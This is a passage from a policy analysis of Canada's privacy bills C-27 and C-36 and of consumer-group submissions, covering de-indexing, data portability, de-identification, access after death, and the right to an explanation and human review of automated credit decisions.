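The English and French texts also differ in a way that the brief does not mention. In English, a parent can act for a child who is not capable of making a request. Read literally, the French allows this only if the child is both unable and unwilling to make the request, so nobody could act for a five-year-old who wants to make one but is too young to do it. A court would probably avoid that result by looking for a meaning common to both versions, which have equal authority in Canada. Still, the drafting error is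 simple to fix, and the group's request to clarify the French text would have given the committee a chance to do so.

Bill C-36 replaces "minor" with "child" but otherwise repeats the mismatch. Its French text still refers to a child who has neither the capacity nor the will to exercise the rights personally.

### Deleting data and hiding search results

The CPPA would have given people a right to have a company delete their data, with exceptions. Plourde criticised one that would have let a company refuse a request if its retention policy already set a date for deletion. Deleting data prevents it from being stolen from the company later, and he mentioned the data breach at Desjardins, a Quebec financial institution that had kept clients' data for a very long time.

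The right to delete would not have helped people harmed by lawfully published information. The group gave the example of a minor crime that still appears years or decades later whenever an employer searches for the person's name. Vis suggested the information might even be about something foolish the person did as a child. The CPPA did not apply to journalism, so the person could not have used it to make a newspaper remove an article. The group instead wanted a right to de-indexing, under which a search engine stops showing a link in its results while the page stays online. Quebec and the European Union already had such a right, but Quebec's had been in force for only a month or two, and Plourde knew of no case that had used it.

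A serious objection to de-indexing is that it can limit freedom of expression. Most people find old articles through search engines, so removing a link can make a true and lawful report almost impossible to find. A search company would usually make the initial decision, and may find it cheaper to remove a link than to defend it. The publisher and readers might never know that the link was removed. Politicians and businesspeople could use the right to hide information that voters or customers need.

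The brief partly recognises this in describing cases where the harm to the person is much greater than the public's interest in the information, but its formal recommendation refers only to harm. Quebec's law is more careful and requires that, where a publication is lawful, the harm be serious and clearly outweigh the public's right to information and freedom of expression. The factors include whether the person is a public figure, whether they were a minor at the time and how long ago the events happened. A federal right would have needed a similar test.

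Bill C-36 does not include a right to de-indexing. People can ask a company to delete data that it handled unlawfully, that they have withdrawn consent for, or that is no longer needed for a service they requested. None of these grounds clearly covers a lawful article in a search engine's results. However, according to Osler, government officials said at a June 2026 briefing that people could use this right to deletion to demand the removal of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) based on their likeness.

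The new bill also drops the retention-policy exception that Plourde had criticised. It instead lets a company refuse to delete data if deletion would harm the company unduly and that harm outweighs the effect on the person of keeping the data. The company makes this judgement first, though it must give the person reasons and inform the commission. Unlike the old exception, the new one also covers minors' data, so in this respect children would be worse off than under Bill C-27.

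### Moving data to another company

A right to data portability lets customers have their data sent from one company to another, which makes it easier to change providers. Under section 72 of the CPPA, the right applied only if both companies belonged to a "data mobility framework" established by regulation, so nobody could use it until the government wrote the regulations. Option consommateurs wanted every company to have this duty from the start, as in Quebec and Europe, with only technical matters such as file formats left to regulation.

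Flinks also objected to this wording because, Letarte said, it let a bank refuse to pass on a customer's financial data, which made it harder to compare mortgages or accounts elsewhere. He wanted participation to be compulsory in the financial sector, with "if" in section 72 replaced by "when". Unlike the group, he did not ask for a duty on all companies.

A framework can set security standards, so that a fraudster can't obtain someone's records by posing as a new provider. It can also spare a small shop the cost of building a transfer system that none of its customers will use. The disadvantage is delay, and the group was correct that people can't use a right that has no start date.

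Parliament passed an open banking act in 2024, before Bill C-27 died. In March 2026, it added a portability right to PIPEDA through a budget bill, and Bill C-36 carries over substantially the same rule. Osler explains that the company sending the data and the company receiving it must still belong to a framework, and that the first federal use of the right is open banking, the sector that interested Flinks. Customers of other companies have to wait for further regulations.

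### Re-identification and privacy by design

De-identified information no longer directly identifies a person, but combining it with other data may reveal who it concerns. For example, a list of customers without names can still reveal a person through their postal code, date of birth and purchases.

The CPPA required companies to take protective measures when they de-identified data, but Option consommateurs pointed out that section 74 did not seem to require them to consider the risk of re-identification directly, and it wanted this duty added. It also objected that the bill did not treat de-identified data as personal information in some situations, such as the sale of a business, and feared that companies would secure the data less well as a result.

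Sébastien Gambs, the privacy researcher who appeared at the same hearing, went further, saying there was no perfect method even for anonymising data, which the bill treated as irreversible. This matters because privacy law generally stops applying once data are anonymous.

Bill C-36 states that de-identified data remain personal information, which largely meets the group's second concern. People would still have no right to see or delete such data. The bill also defines anonymous data as data with no "reasonably foreseeable risk" of identifying someone. This definition is more realistic than one that requires no risk at all, but people could still be identified by methods that nobody foresaw. Section 74 still requires measures that account for the data's sensitivity.

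To make companies prevent problems before launching a product, the group also proposed mandatory privacy impact assessments and a principle of privacy by design, under which a company builds protection into a product from the start. The Privacy Commissioner had noted that Bill C-27 contained neither, while Quebec and Europe had rules of this kind.

Bill C-36 requires an assessment before a company relies on a legitimate interest or sends data outside Canada. A company that develops a connected toy, relies on parents' consent and keeps the data in Canada would not need one under either rule. The bill also requires every company to maintain a privacy management programme, and its test for appropriate purposes includes whether a less intrusive method would work at a similar cost. These requirements could encourage better design, but neither creates the general duty the group wanted.

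### Online accounts after death

People leave behind photos, messages and videos that their relatives may be unable to open. The CPPA would have let only the person legally responsible for an estate use a dead person's right of access, and only to administer the estate. For example, an executor could have asked for records of a debt, but a daughter who wanted her mother's photos would have had no right to them.

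The group proposed that relatives have access to a dead person's data when it would help them grieve, unless that person had decided otherwise. Quebec's reform had already introduced a similar rule, although the brief does not cite it. The group also wanted people to be able to leave binding instructions to delete their accounts or pass them on to someone, as they can in France. Such instructions would settle many disputes, but a mailbox contains messages from living people who never agreed to the family reading them. The brief does not explain how to protect those people.

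Bill C-36 repeats the CPPA's rule almost word for word. The person who administers the estate can exercise the dead person's rights "only for the purpose of that administration", and the bill gives grieving relatives no separate right of access.

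## Contesting an automated decision, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In July 2023 the newspaper *La Presse* reported on a woman who had no debts and could not get financing for a telecommunications device. The company relied on computer systems that based such decisions on a person's level of debt. Option consommateurs cites the case in its brief as an example of an automated decision that may be wrong or poorly founded.

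Two parts of Bill C-27 could have affected this woman. The CPPA covered what the company had to tell her about the decision, and AIDA covered how companies built and ran such systems.

### An explanation, but no second look

Under section 63(3) of the CPPA, the woman could have asked for an explanation if the refusal could have a significant impact on her. The company would have had to give its main reasons, the type of personal information it used and the source of that information. It might have answered that it had checked her file at a credit agency and found that she had borrowed too little. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes this right as a form of "algorithmic transparency".

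Option consommateurs saw two gaps in the bill. People often don't know that a machine made the decision, so they have no reason to ask for an explanation. If they do get one, nothing in the bill let them contest the decision.

The first gap was slightly smaller than the brief suggests. The brief doesn't mention section 62, which would have required companies to publish a general account of how they used automated systems for important decisions. But a paragraph in a privacy policy is easy to miss, and it wouldn't have told the woman whether a system had handled her own application.

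### Levac's three steps

At the hearing, Sébastien Lemire pointed out that Quebec's law let people have an automated decision reviewed and the federal bill did not. In reply, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Levac set out what the group wanted:

1. The company tells the person that the decision was automated.
2. It explains the decision.
3. The person presents their case to a human at the company, who reviews the decision.

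The CPPA already contained the second step. Levac justified the third by citing press reports of people refused credit because of errors in their information.

The case of the woman in *La Presse* is a better argument for review. Someone whose file contains an error can have it corrected and apply again, but her file may have been accurate. The problem was a rule that counted a lack of debt against her, and only a person with the authority to set that rule aside could have helped.

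The proposal was modest, because the company would have reviewed its own decision and could still have refused the financing. Levac did not ask for an appeal to an outside body, or for a duty to give reasons if the reviewer upheld the refusal. A reviewer who sees only the system's score may also just confirm it.

Sébastien Gambs raised a problem with the second step, telling the committee that companies can easily produce explanations that seem realistic but do not reflect what a "black box" system does. Such an explanation could mislead both the customer and the employee reviewing the decision. Gambs wanted each field to have its own standards for explanations, since a bank and a hospital need different ones. He also said that people affected by high-impact systems should be able to reach a human who could get the decision reviewed, and that the bill did not provide for this.

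### Quebec's law and the GDPR

Quebec's rule on automated decisions came into force in September 2023, two months before the hearing. Levac used it as her model, although the brief's passage on automated decisions cites only article 22 of the GDPR. The two laws differ in the decisions they cover and in the rights they give people.

| | CPPA | Quebec's law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have a significant impact, even if a human has the final say | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing, whatever their impact | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects |
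| Notice | A general public account | Individual notice, at the latest with the decision | Notice that the company makes such decisions |
| Explanation | On request | On request | On request |
| Human review | None | A chance to present observations to an employee who can review the decision | A general ban on such decisions; where a contract or consent exception applies, a right to human intervention and to contest the decision |

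Article 22 of the GDPR contains both the ban on fully automated decisions and the right to contest them, while other articles deal with notice and explanations. The brief describes article 22 as a right to refuse to be subject to a fully automated decision but leaves out the exceptions. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if the law authorises them. A phone company would probably rely on the contract or on consent. So in Europe the woman probably could not have ruled out an automated decision, but she could have demanded that a human get involved. Quebec offers something similar, though its chance to present observations is somewhat weaker than a right to contest the decision.

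Both laws have a weakness that the CPPA avoided. If they cover only fully automated decisions, a company can argue that they don't apply because an employee approved the computer's answer. The CPPA's definition also included technology that merely assists a human. The European Union's Court of Justice limited such arguments on 7 December 2023, a week after the hearing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

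The group's recommendation asks for notice and review whenever a company uses an automated decision system. Under the CPPA's definition, that would have included tools that only help an employee decide, going further than Quebec's law. The group's argument in the brief is narrower, criticising the lack of any way to contest decisions by "entirely automated" systems. The broader version would have protected more people, but companies would have had to send many more notices, including for routine software.

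### What AIDA would have required

Option consommateurs proposed nothing on AIDA in its brief or testimony.

As tabled, AIDA required those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output". It left the definition of "high-impact" to future regulations. The minister's amendments of November 2023 would instead have defined the term by a list of seven classes of use, which the government could change by regulation. According to the guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the second class covered systems used to decide whether to provide someone with a service, which type, at what cost and with what priority. The financing decision would probably have fallen into this class. The other classes covered employment, biometric data, online content, health care and emergency services, courts,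 and police.

Even so, AIDA might not have applied if the company had used a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone without a borrowing history. The amended definition of an AI system required a model that makes inferences, in order to exclude ordinary computing. The CPPA would still have applied, because its definition of an automated decision system included rules-based software.

If AIDA did apply, the amendments would have divided the duties according to each company's role. A company that sold a scoring system would have had to assess the effects of the system's intended and foreseeable uses. The phone company, as the operator, would have had to manage the remaining risks, arrange for human oversight, keep records and give users a way to comment on how well the system worked.

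These duties concerned the system as a whole. Human oversight, for example, required people to supervise the system's operation but not to reconsider a particular refusal. The requirement to let users comment came closest to what the woman needed, but the guide mentions no duty to answer a complaint or change a decision. The "user" of a scoring system may also be the company's employee rather than the customer.

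Sehl Mellouli told the committee that a system that is right 97% of the time is wrong 3% of the time, and that it is hard to know whether a particular person is among the 3%. A company could have tested such a system properly, met its duties under AIDA and still have refused the woman for a bad reason. A right to review would have let her challenge that refusal.

AIDA's definitions would also have limited its use in this case. Its definition of harm included economic loss, so the company might have had to consider the losses of people it wrongly refused. But it defined biased output as unjustified adverse treatment on grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex and age, and having no debts is not one of those grounds. The rule might still have raised a concern about bias if it mainly excluded young people or recent immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history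 in Canada.

The amendments would have required the operator of an AI system to tell people they were communicating with a machine if they could mistake it for a human. That duty would not have required anyone to tell the woman that an algorithm had turned down her application.

### Who would have enforced AIDA

Under the original text, the minister would have enforced AIDA with the help of an AI and Data Commissioner from the minister's own department. Some of those consulted feared a conflict of interest, because the department also promotes economic development. The amendments would have let the commissioner audit companies, enter their premises and test their systems. The minister would have kept the power to order corrective measures, and the commissioner would have stayed in the department.

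Gambs wanted a different regulator. When asked whether several agencies should share oversight of AI, he said one body should audit privacy, fairness and explanations together, because engineers have to balance them in the same model. He thought this body should build on the Privacy Commissioner's expertise.

Neither version of AIDA's enforcement rules gave the refused customer a remedy, such as a review, compensation or the financing itself. An investigation might have led the company to fix its system or pay a penalty, which would have helped later applicants. If the customer suspected discrimination, she would have had to turn to human rights law.

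### What others wanted from AIDA

Some civil society groups wanted to start again on AIDA. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of Canadian organisations, called for the act's withdrawal and objected that it exempted AI systems controlled by defence and intelligence agencies.

Businesses mostly wanted clearer and narrower duties. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that developers feared being held responsible for systems after other companies had put them into use, and that businesses worried about the cost of following different definitions in different countries. The amendments addressed both concerns by dividing the duties among companies and moving the definition of AI closer to the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

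The witnesses at the group's own hearing took less clear-cut positions. Mellouli said the bill did not go far enough in regulating "black box" systems, but he also warned that very tight limits on data could slow companies down in a competitive field. Letarte declined to comment on AI because he wasn't an expert.

### The 2024 submission on computing power

Option consommateurs returned to automated decisions in 2024, in its response to the federal consultation on computing power for AI. The group supported building computing infrastructure owned and controlled in Canada.

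The first concern was privacy. Companies train AI on what people post online, which can include forum discussions of mental health or photos of young children. The data can stay on a company's servers after the person deletes the original post, and researchers have extracted names, addresses and photos from generative AI systems. A company without its own computers may rent capacity in a country with weaker privacy rules. The group thought that doing the computing in Canada would ensure that Canadian rules applied.

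The second reason was the risk of harm from automated decisions about loans and insurance, for which the group again cited the woman with no debts. It argued that infrastructure in Canada would help ensure that companies took measures against such risks, and it pointed to AIDA's duties on high-impact systems. It compared that category, which was still undefined, with the high-risk uses listed in the European Union's AI Act, which include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

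The privacy argument is reasonable, though PIPEDA already holds a company responsible for data it sends to a service provider, including one abroad. The argument about automated decisions is weaker, because a system in Montreal can refuse someone for the same bad reason as one in Virginia, and AIDA was not in force. The submission also doesn't mention the minister's proposed list of seven classes, which would have covered many credit decisions, although Parliament had not adopted it.

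The comparison with Europe could have gone further, because the EU's act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. This shows that an AI law can combine duties on companies with rights for individuals, which AIDA did not do.

### Automated decisions under Bill C-36

Bill C-36 keeps the right to an explanation and adds most of the review that Levac asked for. Under subsection 63(6), a company must let people make written representations to an employee who can review the decision.

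Blakes' *Third time's the charm* notes that the bill's definition of an automated decision system still includes technology that assists human judgment. The new right therefore covers decisions in which an employee has the final say. The federal bill is now stronger in this respect than Quebec's law, the group's model, which does not cover such decisions.

The wording requires the company to let a customer write to an employee who *can* review the decision, but doesn't expressly require that employee to review it or reply. Companies have 30 days to answer a request under section 63, with a possible extension of up to 30 more, but it is unclear whether a customer's written representations count as such a request. A breach of the section also carries no penalty.

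The bill does not adopt Levac's first step. Companies must publish a general account of their automated systems, as under the CPPA, but sections 62 and 63 do not require them to tell each person that a system played a part in a decision. The woman would still have to suspect this and ask in writing. The company would have to help her prepare the request if she needed it, and answer in plain language. Requiring companies to add a sentence to the refusal letter saying that a system was involved would make these rights much easier to use.

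Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* points out that the bill also changes the threshold for disclosure. The CPPA applied to decisions that could have a significant impact, while Bill C-36 refers to a "legal or similarly significant effect", close to the GDPR's wording. European case law suggests that refusing to finance a phone can meet this threshold, though a company might argue that it is too minor. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian customer who was denied a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check had a right to an explanation of how the check worked. The ruling does not bind Canadian authorities, but it involves a very similar refusal.

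Bill C-36 contains no replacement for AIDA. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law* describes AI regulation as "unbundled" from the privacy bill. Bill C-36 omits the requirements AIDA would have imposed on high-impact systems, including risk assessments and measures against bias.

Other federal rules address some of the same issues. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination by banks and phone companies whether or not they use AI, and Bill C-34, the online harms bill, would regulate some chatbots. A federal directive governs automated decisions by government departments. The federal banking regulator has issued a guideline, effective May 2027, on how banks and insurers should manage the risks of their models, including AI, but it does not apply to phone companies.
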